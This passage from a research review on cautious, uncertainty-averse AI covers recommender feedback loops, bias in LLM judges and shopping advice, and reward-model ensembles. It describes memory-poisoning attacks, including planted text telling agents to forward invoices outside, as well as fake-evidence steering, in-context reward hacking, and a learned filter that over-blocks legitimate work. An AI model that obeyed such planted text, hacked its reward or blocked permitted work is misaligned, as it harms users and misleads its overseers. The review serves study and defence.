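| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender scored highest when judged by the preferences it had given its users, but below zero when judged by either the preferences they had started with or the ones they would have developed undisturbed. The penalty raised both of these scores well above the shortsighted recommender's, but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. The penalty is itself a form of caution, since it keeps the recommender close to changes that the designers trust. Ashton and Franklin object that it would also suppress changes people welcome, such as coming to enjoy a kind of music they had wanted to like.

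Carroll and colleagues built the predictable regions into the simulation and chose a setting in which a long-run system would act on its incentive. They say that not all real settings will be like this. The simulation therefore shows what happens if people are easier to predict in some states and a recommender can move them into those states.

A recommender can also change people without gaining anything from it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender designed on the assumption that users' preferences never change, although they shift towards what it recommends. The algorithm cannot represent its influence on users, so it cannot plan that influence. Yet the more it relies on what has already worked instead of exploring, the more it can polarise them. Under other conditions, it learns the population's preferences well despite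 the false assumption. Polarisation among a platform's users therefore doesn't by itself show that training led the system to seek it.

### Evidence from real platforms

Field experiments give the best evidence that recommenders change people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm shifted opinions in a conservative direction. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it, apparently because they still followed accounts it had led them to.

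This supports the idea that a feed can have lasting effects on attitudes. It gives less support to the rest of Russell's claim, because the algorithm had no significant effect on partisanship or on hostility between the parties. The experiment also didn't measure whether users became easier to predict.

Studies of what people watch and buy mostly find that better recommendations spread consumption more widely. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, all Netflix employees, analysed an experiment on more than 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender while the other received every improvement. The improvements increased viewing and moved it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure. In their explanation, a recommender falls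 back on popular titles when it has too little data about the others, and better inference from the same data makes it do so less. This resembles the way a cautious agent prefers action B because it has a hundred records of it.

*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes similar results from Spotify and the furniture shop Wayfair, where personalised recommendations increased variety across the whole system. But overall variety can increase even as each person becomes more predictable. Suppose 100 people choose at random among the same ten podcasts, so a guess about anyone's next choice is right 10 percent of the time. If a recommender then gives each person a different favourite, and they listen to nothing else, the number of podcasts in use rises from 10 to 100 and every guess is right. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that some studies find recommendations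 widen a person's choices, while others find they narrow them.

Researchers have studied predictability itself less. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) estimates it from the entropy of each user's history and finds that people who consume fewer niche items tend to be more predictable. This is only a correlation, which may arise because people with regular habits choose popular items. If the relationship were causal, the Netflix improvements would probably have made viewers slightly less predictable.

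An experiment on a short-video platform shows how a recommender's choices limit what it learns. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. The platform temporarily promoted these videos between 1 and 5 in the morning. Among people who could receive them, late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

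Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that those users liked them and kept showing them few. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender then showed more related content. In this account, the recommender discovered tastes that users already had rather than creating them, which counts against Russell's claim. The result fits the second position better, because the platform retrained its recommender by changing the data it received, though not in the direction the platform intended.

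To test Russell's claim directly, researchers would randomly assign people to a long-run or a shortsighted recommender, then measure how well one fixed program could predict their choices before and after. With the program fixed, better prediction could come only from changes in the people. None of these field experiments made that comparison. Their evidence also applies to cautious agents only by analogy, since platforms generally train recommenders to increase engagement, not to avoid uncertainty.

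### Rearranging a workspace for a robot

People often deliberately make the world more predictable for machines. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) gives the example of Amazon, which changed the layout of its warehouses to suit its robots, covered skylights to reduce glare and turned the air conditioning to blow sideways. It also mentions proposals to put barcodes on traffic signs for self-driving cars.

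They use the same idea to prevent damage. A robot that pushes a box across a room may dirty a rug that its designers forgot to include in its model. Instead of retraining the robot, a person can lay a protective sheet over the rug. In their method, the person picks the change with the largest value of

(harm before − harm after) − cost of the change

and undoes it if the robot can no longer do its job well enough. If the dirt counts as 10, the sheet reduces it to 1 and laying it costs 3, the change is worth 6.

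The warehouse robot that blocks the entrances makes a similar calculation but leaves out the inconvenience to people. Having a person decide doesn't guarantee a fair calculation either, because a manager who benefits from the robot may underestimate how much the change inconveniences everyone else.

### Feedback loops around language-model agents

Language-model agents can change their surroundings and then receive the results as new input, so they may improve a score without further training. In the doctoral thesis *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, Pan (2026) calls the harmful form of this "in-context reward hacking". The experiments used models released by early 2024, including GPT-4, and much more capable agents have since replaced them.

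In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote posts for Twitter and revised them over several rounds of feedback. The posts became more engaging and more toxic, even when the model had explicit instructions to avoid toxicity. The effect was stronger in larger Claude 3 models than in smaller ones. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used simulated tools that sometimes returned errors. Both models found ways around the errors, but the more errors they tried to get around, the more unsafe actions they took.

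These agents had no penalty for uncertainty, and Pan measured engagement, task success and harm, not how predictable the surroundings became. The experiments show that a feedback loop can push a deployed agent towards a higher score, with harmful side effects, without any change to the model. If the score included a penalty for uncertainty, the same kind of loop might favour simpler surroundings, but that would need to be tested separately.

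## Whether language models can be steered through what they already know

Today's language-model assistants do not subtract a penalty for uncertainty when they answer a question. The penalty for straying from a reference policy applies only during training. But assistants may still have learned to prefer the familiar, because some names, phrasings and opinions are far more common than others in their training text. If so, someone who makes a product or a claim familiar to a model could steer its advice, as the drug company steered the pessimistic dosing system by paying for honest trials.

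### What would count as the same weakness

An assistant has the cautious agent's weakness if seeing more of an option makes the assistant more likely to choose it, even when the extra exposure gives no reason to think the option is better. In the example with actions A, B and C, adding true records of C changed the agent's choice although C's average stayed at 0.45.

Several other habits look like uncertainty aversion. An assistant may recommend a famous brand because it has read that the products are good, which is ordinary learning. It may assume that an unknown brand is probably worse, which is often reasonable. It may choose a familiar name only to break a tie, or obey an instruction that someone has slipped into its notes. People can exploit all these habits, but making the assistant less averse to uncertainty wouldn't remove them.

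The clearest test would use something familiar that has a bad reputation. Suppose a model's training data included thousands of poor reviews of one hotel chain and nothing about another. A model that chose by expected quality alone would pick the unknown chain, but a sufficiently uncertainty-averse model would pick the familiar one because its penalty for the unknown would outweigh the poor reviews. The studies of brands and news sources below don't run exactly this test, but some of their results are relevant to it.

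### Judges that favour probable text

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, both to rank models and to supply rewards for training. A judge's familiarity with a text is fairly easy to measure, because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity summarises these probabilities. A perplexity of 4 means the model was on average as uncertain about each token as in a choice among four equally likely ones.

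Perplexity measures surprise, not epistemic uncertainty. A judge that marks down high-perplexity text is therefore more like the Tetris agent that avoided surprise than like an agent that avoids epistemic uncertainty.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) had eight models judge pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 had the strongest bias towards its own answers. It agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other one.

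Wataoka and colleagues then looked at perplexity in the six models for which they could calculate it. Most favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so clearly more than people did. The comparison with people matters because fluent text is often better, so some preference for it is justified. For most of the judges, it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves. The researchers concluded that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text, since models tend to assign high probability to their own text. They couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the most biased judge, so they couldn't test this explanation on it.

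### How much of the bias probability explains

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation on four families of openly available models from 2024: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. No judge saw its own answers, but some saw answers from another model in the same family. The judges made 9,312 comparisons in all.

Awuni and colleagues measured judges' bias toward their own model family by comparing how different judges evaluated the same answers. Yi's answers got 49.7 percent support from the Yi judge and 42.1 percent from the others, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. All four families showed such an advantage, which averaged 6.7 points. Measuring only whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to other families' answers would confuse bias with quality. By that measure, Qwen looked very biased and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were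 the best and Yi's the worst.

In the statistical model, coming from the judge's own family multiplied an answer's odds of support by about 1.35. Controlling for human opinions of the answers did not reduce this effect, but controlling for how probable the judge found each answer reduced it to about 1.12. Judges found text from their own family much more predictable, with a perplexity of about 2 compared with about 4 for other text.

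Awuni and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that probability causes the preference. Models in the same family might favor a certain kind of answer, which would make such answers both more probable and more highly rated. To settle the question, researchers would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality. Reversing the order of the answers also changed the judges' verdict in 55.4 percent of pairs. Someone who wanted to influence these judges might gain more by controlling the order than by making the text familiar.

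Probability explains less of the bias between languages. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked seven judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They told the judges to ignore the language, but when the question was in English, most judges still favoured the English answer. In a closer analysis of one judge, the correlation between its preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation.

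When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Beyond perplexity, language helped explain the judge's choices most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. These results may understate the role of perplexity, because the researchers had another model rewrite the answers before measuring it, which added noise.

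The part of the preference for English that perplexity doesn't explain could be closer to real caution. Some judges did barely better than chance in Yoruba and Swahili, so they may have chosen the English answer because it was the only one they could assess. This is speculative and doesn't fit every judge, since one almost always preferred the non-English answer when the question was in the same language.

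The strongest evidence against a general preference for probable text comes from *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which compared answers of nearly equal quality. Two separate models scored the answers of 20 others to 100 questions. Each of the 20 then compared its own answers with answers that had received nearly the same score. The study counted how often each model chose its own answer whichever answer came first, and subtracted how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer when comparing answers from two other models. Eight models favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it and three were close to neutral.

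| Model | Chose own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

If models generally assign the highest probability to their own text and judges favour probable text, nearly all the differences should be positive. The study didn't measure perplexity, so it can't show what outweighed familiarity in the nine models with negative differences. Later training may have made them critical of their own style. The study also relies on the two scoring models to decide which answers are equally good, and those models may be biased.

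### A known brand among invented ones

Shopping advice allows a more direct test, because researchers can invent brands that no model has seen. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three models to recommend one of ten skincare products. One came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine came from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. The models picked the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with the one in ten expected by chance. The same happened with charging cables and batteries.

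This consistent preference for the real brand was easy to overcome. When an invented brand clearly had better specifications, the models chose the real one only about 3 percent of the time. In direct comparisons, averaged over the models, an invented brand was chosen over the real one half the time if it had a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3 percent lower or 1.6 times as many reviews.

The average hides a large difference between the models.

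| Model | Chose the invented brand with about 0.1 more stars | Chose the invented brand with a made-up clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 55% |

Even when the invented brand had the largest rating advantages that Chu and Hou tried, Claude chose it over the familiar brand only about 42 percent of the time. The break-even point of 0.075 stars therefore doesn't apply to Claude.

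Brand explained only 1.2 percent of the variation in how the models ranked products, while price, rating and reviews explained 82.4 percent. These shares depend on how widely the experimenters varied the specifications. Among products of medium quality, the real brand ranked 1.5 out of 10 on average, and the invented ones ranked 5.6. A brand name can therefore matter a great deal in a market where most products are similar, even though it matters little when products differ a lot.

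The second column of the table shows an easier way to steer the models than making a brand famous. In those tests, the products were identical except that the invented brand's description cited a clinical trial that never took place. On average, this citation was worth as much as 0.17 extra stars. A more extravagant version of the claim was even more effective on GPT-4o-mini, which chose the invented brand 92.5 percent of the time, but Claude chose it only 8.8 percent of the time. Claims of limited stock had little effect on any model except GPT-4o-mini.

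When one invented brand in the full set of ten products made such a claim, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100 to 19.8 percent. When all nine invented brands made the claim, the share returned to 93.8 percent, because the claims no longer distinguished the products and the familiar name again decided the choice. An unknown brand can therefore displace a familiar one by faking evidence, but it loses most of that advantage once its competitors do the same.

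These results fit a mild aversion to the unknown, but also a model that predicts slightly better quality from a brand it has read about. Chu and Hou acknowledge that their brand effect combines name recognition with everything else the model learned about the brand.

The test with extra reviews comes closest to separating the amount of evidence from its content, because it added reviews without changing the average rating. An agent with an uncertainty penalty of 1/√n for n reviews would also favour a product with more reviews. But going from 5,000 reviews to 8,000 lowers that penalty only from 0.014 to 0.011, while the brand name was worth about 0.075 stars. The penalty would need a weight of about 25 to cancel the name's advantage. The models probably treated the number of reviews as a sign of popularity and quality, not as a reason to be more certain of the rating.

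A familiar name also helps only if the model sees it. In a small additional experiment, a search program first selected five of the ten products by comparing their descriptions with the request. When no competitor made special claims, the program never selected the real brand, so the models never recommended it. Many shopping assistants use a search step, and whoever controls it may influence recommendations more than the model's own preferences do.

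### When brand preferences form

Language models often recommend a different brand from the one they usually name, so familiarity doesn't seem to determine their recommendations. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, compared the brands that 102 models named and picked in 42 categories of product or service. Asked to name a running-shoe brand, the models usually said Nike. Asked to recommend some and then pick one, they usually chose Brooks. Overall, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories. When asked to name a brand, a model gave its usual answer 89 percent of the time, but it picked that brand only 31 percent of the time.

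Parikh compared successive versions of three open models to find out when this difference arises. Each model first learned to predict text, then learned from examples to answer questions. It then went through preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to make the better one more probable. The table shows each model's probability of choosing the widely picked brand over the widely named one after the first stage, and how much that probability changed during preference optimisation.

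| Model | After learning to predict text | Change during preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | +24 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | +11 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | +16 points |

Preference optimisation tended to favour brands that the model had originally found less obvious, which is evidence against a simple preference for the familiar. This kind of training normally pulls the model towards an earlier version of itself, but the recommendations still changed. When Parikh sampled answers from OLMo 3 7B instead of calculating probabilities, however, the shift appeared only in the final stage of reinforcement learning, so its timing is less certain for that model.

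The preference data contained hardly any brand comparisons. Only three of the 260,000 pairs for OLMo 3 contained a relevant request for advice where the better answer named the eventually favoured brand first. The change also affected choices other than brands. When choosing a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5 percent after the first stage and 67 percent after preference optimisation.

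Parikh suspects that the models learned a general taste from the AI judges that decided which answers were better. Tulu had a single judge, GPT-4o, and preference optimisation moved Tulu's picks 8 points towards the brands that a later version of GPT-4o recommends. If that explanation is right, someone who controls the judge could influence recommendations that never appear in the training data, and searching the data for the brand's name would turn up almost nothing suspicious.

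This is consistent with the experiment with invented brands. Nike and Brooks are both familiar to the models, so choosing Brooks doesn't mean choosing an unfamiliar brand. A model could avoid names it has never seen and still prefer a specialist brand to the market leader.

The origin of a preference is harder to identify when researchers have only a model's recommendations. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions on ten topics, including airlines and hotels. The American models, GPT and Gemini, markedly favoured American names, while the Chinese model, DeepSeek, was more balanced. American names may be more common in the training text, but the models might equally have learned to prefer them later, as Parikh's results suggest.

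### Trusted names on other people's articles

An attacker may not need to build a reputation if a model will accept content because it carries a trusted publisher's name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of articles with essentially the same content but different publishers' names. Several of the larger models consistently preferred certain publishers, while smaller models had weaker preferences. The models with strong preferences mostly preferred the same publishers.

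They then used real coverage of 3,855 news events. For each event, a model had to choose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning source. Most models chose right-leaning articles less often, and showing them the sources made the difference larger. When the researchers swapped the source labels, the choices followed the labels, and models chose a right-leaning article more often when it carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to be biased towards any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

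The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when its name was on health research, but only 19 percent when it was on computer-vision research. A model that only preferred familiar names would have chosen the journal about as often in both cases. The difference looks more like a learned judgment about which subjects each source is reliable on.

Khan and colleagues also searched ten large collections of training text for sources that appear together with the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count, above those of CNN and the BBC, but the models ranked it low and the other two high. This is the closest result to the hotel test, because the models did not favour a name that appeared often. However, the count covers only one phrase, and the text around it may well criticise the source, so it is a weak measure of a model's total familiarity with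 each name.

Recognising a source still affects a model's preferences somewhat. One model preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its full name, but only 53 percent of the time under its X handle, which the model apparently failed to connect with the organisation. Mistaken recognition is more useful to an attacker than failed recognition. If a label is enough to make a model trust an article, an attacker can put a trusted outlet's name, or a close imitation of it, on an article the outlet never published.

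### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots by flooding the web involves the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites published millions of articles a year but had few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that AI systems were the intended audience. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time.

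A study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* later in 2025 disputed the idea that the network had deliberately trained chatbots to trust it. In its test, four chatbots repeated disinformation in about 5 percent of their answers and referred to the network's sites in about 8 percent, often with a warning that the information was disputed. The researchers thought these references mainly reflected gaps in reliable coverage. A chatbot that searches the web about an obscure claim may find little except the sites that invented it.

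The results differ partly because of the questions asked. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to have spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. This shows how a chatbot behaves in unfavourable conditions, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter the problem. Neither result shows what the network's owners intended.

The two explanations are compatible, because flooding works best where there is little else to find. Fifty planted articles make up 91 percent of the coverage if there are 5 reliable ones, but only 1 percent if there are 5,000. An operator could therefore succeed by targeting topics with little reliable coverage, without changing a model's general beliefs. An operator might also get false material into training data, though the number of documents needed varies greatly with the intended effect.

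Caution could help here if the assistant measured its ignorance properly. It would then recognise thin coverage and either decline to answer or say that it had found no reliable source. But if it estimated its ignorance by counting articles, the flood would make it more confident, because it would count copies of one article as separate evidence. The cautious agent had the same weakness when a clerical error doubled the records of A.

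### Planted memories

Many agents now keep a memory between sessions, so an attacker can make something familiar to an agent without changing the model's training. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, studied a data-analysis agent that runs on GPT-4o. The agent saves records of completed tasks and retrieves similar ones as examples when it gets a new task. When the agent processes an innocent-looking document supplied by the attacker, it adds false records of past successes to its memory. These records recommend bad practices, such as skipping a check on the data, and describe them as safe.

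In the experiment, the agent's memory held 100 ordinary records and 10 planted ones. The researchers gave the agent 12 ordinary tasks, for which it retrieved 48 records, 23 of them planted. Planted records made up 9 percent of the memory but 48 percent of what the agent retrieved. The attacker had written the planted records to resemble common requests, and the agent retrieved any record that matched in wording or in meaning.

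Srivastava and He say that the agent then imitates the bad practices, but they measured only which records it retrieved. The experiment was also small, and the attacker knew which files the agent would read.

The attack in *MemoryGraft* makes a harmful action look like something that has already gone well, which resembles staging a precedent for Cohen and Hutter's agent. But their agent would need to see a good result, whereas the *MemoryGraft* agent accepts a written report of one.

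*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do after an attacker plants a memory. The tests covered five memory systems and 155 sequences of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging. In each run, the attacker added one piece of text to something the agent read during its first task, then did nothing more. The text might, for example, falsely say that the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to an outside address.

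The table shows results for agents based on GPT-5.6-Luna when all tasks in a sequence were the same type. A run counts as affected if the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task. For the last column, another AI model had repeatedly rewritten the planted text to make it more effective against that memory system.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Runs affected | Runs affected by rewritten text |
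|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.8% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

Storing the planted text was nearly always easy, except in Mem0, which extracts short facts from each session and often left the text out. With the original wording, the agent did what the attacker wanted in about a quarter of the later tasks in which it retrieved the text, and in only 14 percent with Mem0. Rewriting the text helped the attacker mainly by making the agent more likely to act on it once retrieved. With Letta, its rate of doing so rose from 24 to 64 percent.

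A planted memory could also reinforce itself, because an agent that acted on the text sometimes saved a record of doing so, which it could retrieve in later tasks. With A-MEM, these records were involved in 40 percent of the retrievals of planted material, and in 63 percent after the rewriting. The agent may mistake several memories with the same recommendation for an established habit.

A long history of harmless use weakened the attack. In another set of runs, the agents handled mixed tasks after about 50 harmless conversations had filled their memory. The planted text then influenced at most 5.3 percent of later tasks, and none with Letta. But with Memora it still affected at least one later task in 45.2 percent of runs. The harmless records probably draw some of the agent's attention away from the planted one, much as genuine data diluted false readings in the water-treatment experiment.

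These experiments show that outsiders can steer agents through their memory, but they provide little evidence that the steering works because the agents are averse to uncertainty. The planted text in *MemoryDojo* tells the agent what to do, so an agent with no such aversion could obey it just as readily. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers could plant true records that contain no instructions and vary only how many support each option.

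### Defences that learn to refuse

Researchers reported in November 2026 that a defence which learns from attacks can become over-restrictive and stay that way. The effect is similar to that of the false-doubt attacks described earlier, except that the system becomes too cautious by learning from real attacks.

A simplified example shows why such caution might last. Suppose a filter blocks a type of request once attacks make up more than 20 percent of past requests of that type. It has seen 100 requests to pay invoices, 2 of them attacks. To stop an organisation from paying its invoices, an attacker sends 23 obvious attacks in the form of invoices. The filter catches them all, but attacks now make up 25 of its 123 records, or 20.3 percent, so it starts to block every invoice.

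Recording two more harmless invoices would bring the share back down to 20 percent and end the blocking. But the filter blocks those invoices too, so it never records them as harmless. It has the same problem as the cautious agent that stops trying an action after a few misleadingly bad results. To fix this, a person would have to review some of the blocked requests and add the harmless ones to the filter's records.

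## Whether caution stops a language model from exploiting its reward

A language model can learn to exploit its reward model without any outside attacker. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, such as long or flattering ones, reinforcement learning will tend to make the language model produce more of those answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. It exploits errors in the scoring, whereas wireheading tampers with the scoring mechanism itself.

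Developers use two forms of caution against reward hacking. They lower an answer's score when the reward looks uncertain, and they penalise the model for straying from its reference policy.

### Combining several scores

Developers can't tell from a single reward model how far to trust its score, but they can train several and see where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: the average, which is the only one that ignores disagreement; the lowest score; and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

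Hahami and colleagues showed in June 2026 that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

cautious score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

where r stands for each reward model's score and β is the weight of the penalty for straying from the reference policy. The formula describes an imaginary opponent who can shift weight towards the lower scores but pays a price for doing so, which β sets. If β is very large, the opponent can't afford to shift anything, and the result is the average. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

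Suppose five reward models score three answers out of 10.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance | Formula with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 9, 9, 9, 9, 3 | 7.8 | 3 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Detailed | 8, 8, 8, 8, 5 | 7.4 | 5 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Plain | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The average picks the bold answer, the lowest score picks the plain one, and the variance penalty picks the detailed one. The formula picks the bold answer when β is 10, the detailed one when β is 1, and the plain one when β is 0.5.

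The variance penalty can be too harsh when β is small. With β = 0.5, it gives the bold answer a score of 2.0, although no reward model scored that answer below 3. The full formula gives 3.8. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of their distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71 percent.

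### Early results with ensembles

In the first experiments, Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained ensembles of five smaller ones to imitate its preferences. They had a language model write up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest combined score. Both pessimistic rules for combining the scores prevented reward hacking completely, but averaging the scores did not when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

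In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules also needed a small penalty for straying from the reference policy. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion two months later, using preferences from real people. They trained 25 reward models for each task, starting from five separately pretrained language models. On familiar data, the reward models were almost equally accurate. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

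This diversity made ensembles more useful. In a summarising task, answers chosen with a single reward model beat the original model's answers 85.3 percent of the time. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3 percent, and one whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90 percent. Coste and colleagues had varied only the last stage of training, so their ensembles were the less diverse kind.

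Even the more diverse ensembles failed in some ways, because every member rewarded the same undesirable changes. About 8 percent of the answers in a chat assistant's preference data contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, however, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of errors.

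Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from their training data. Training can push a language model toward outputs far from that data, where all the reward models extrapolate the same pattern and err in the same direction.

### When all the scorers are wrong together

Pessimistic scoring can favour a mistake that all the reward models share. Suppose we add a padded answer to the three in the table, and all five reward models give it 7 although users would give it 3. It ranks behind the bold and detailed answers on average score, but first in every cautious column, because the reward models agree on its score. Training a language model on a cautious score can therefore steer it towards answers that all its reward models overrate.

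Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that an error shared by all the judges can't be detected from their scores alone. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error, so if five judges all give an answer a 7, its true quality could be 7 with no error, or 3 with a shared error of 4. The scores, and how much the judges disagree, are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence.

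They also use a standard formula for how much independent information a panel provides:

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In one of their tests, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be better, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own mistakes would look like mistakes that all the others shared.

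*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. As an ensemble of reward models grows, the effect of their independent errors shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. The language model then behaves as if it had been trained with a single reward model containing only the shared error.

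*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a multiple-choice benchmark from October 2026, gives an idea of how common shared errors are. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but majority voting couldn't identify which one.

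### Recent tests of ensembles

Afrin and Shihab compared the scoring rules on 120 school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The average of the judges' scores selected a correct answer for 12 problems, and the best single judge did so for 9. The two pessimistic rules, the lowest score and the variance penalty, each did so for 13. Combining judges seems to help a little, but the pessimistic rules beat the plain average by only one problem, which is too small a difference to show whether pessimism helps.

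A model can learn to exploit its reward when the search goes on for longer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) rewarded a model for mathematics answers that an evaluating model considered correct, without checking them against the real answers. The trained model's accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent. With much more training, its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because it had learned to write empty justifications, such as insisting that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

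Using four evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model found phrases that most of them scored highly. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, which gives a lot of weight to a single low score. If three evaluators give an answer a 99 percent chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1 percent, the combined figure is only 31 percent. It therefore seems unlikely that the collapse happened because three high scores outweighed one low one.

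Showing the evaluator the correct answer in 1 percent of cases largely prevented the collapse. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof, since those answers are outside evidence, which agreement within a panel can't provide.

### Other ways to measure uncertainty

Some recent methods estimate uncertainty without relying only on disagreement between reward models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one reward model to give a range of plausible scores, then reduce the influence of answers with a wide range. A common training method compares each answer's score with the average for its group. In their example, a confusing answer that wrongly scores 20 raises the average to 9, so training discourages a good answer that scored 8. They report less reward hacking with their method. But their guarantee assumes that new answers resemble those used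 to check the ranges, and reward hacking tends to break that assumption.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures uncertainty by combining disagreement between value estimates with disagreement between human raters. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in small grid worlds and simulated robots, not in language models. Singha assumes that large reward errors occur only where measured uncertainty is high. The padded answer violates this assumption because its error is large but its measured uncertainty is zero.

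*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a method that uses familiarity in a sense closer to the one used for other cautious agents. The language model writes several answers, and the selection rule subtracts a penalty from each answer's score, with a larger penalty for more atypical answers. This could catch an unusual answer that every reward model overrates, but it would also penalize good answers that are unusual and miss mistakes in the model's usual answers.

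### What the reference policy allows

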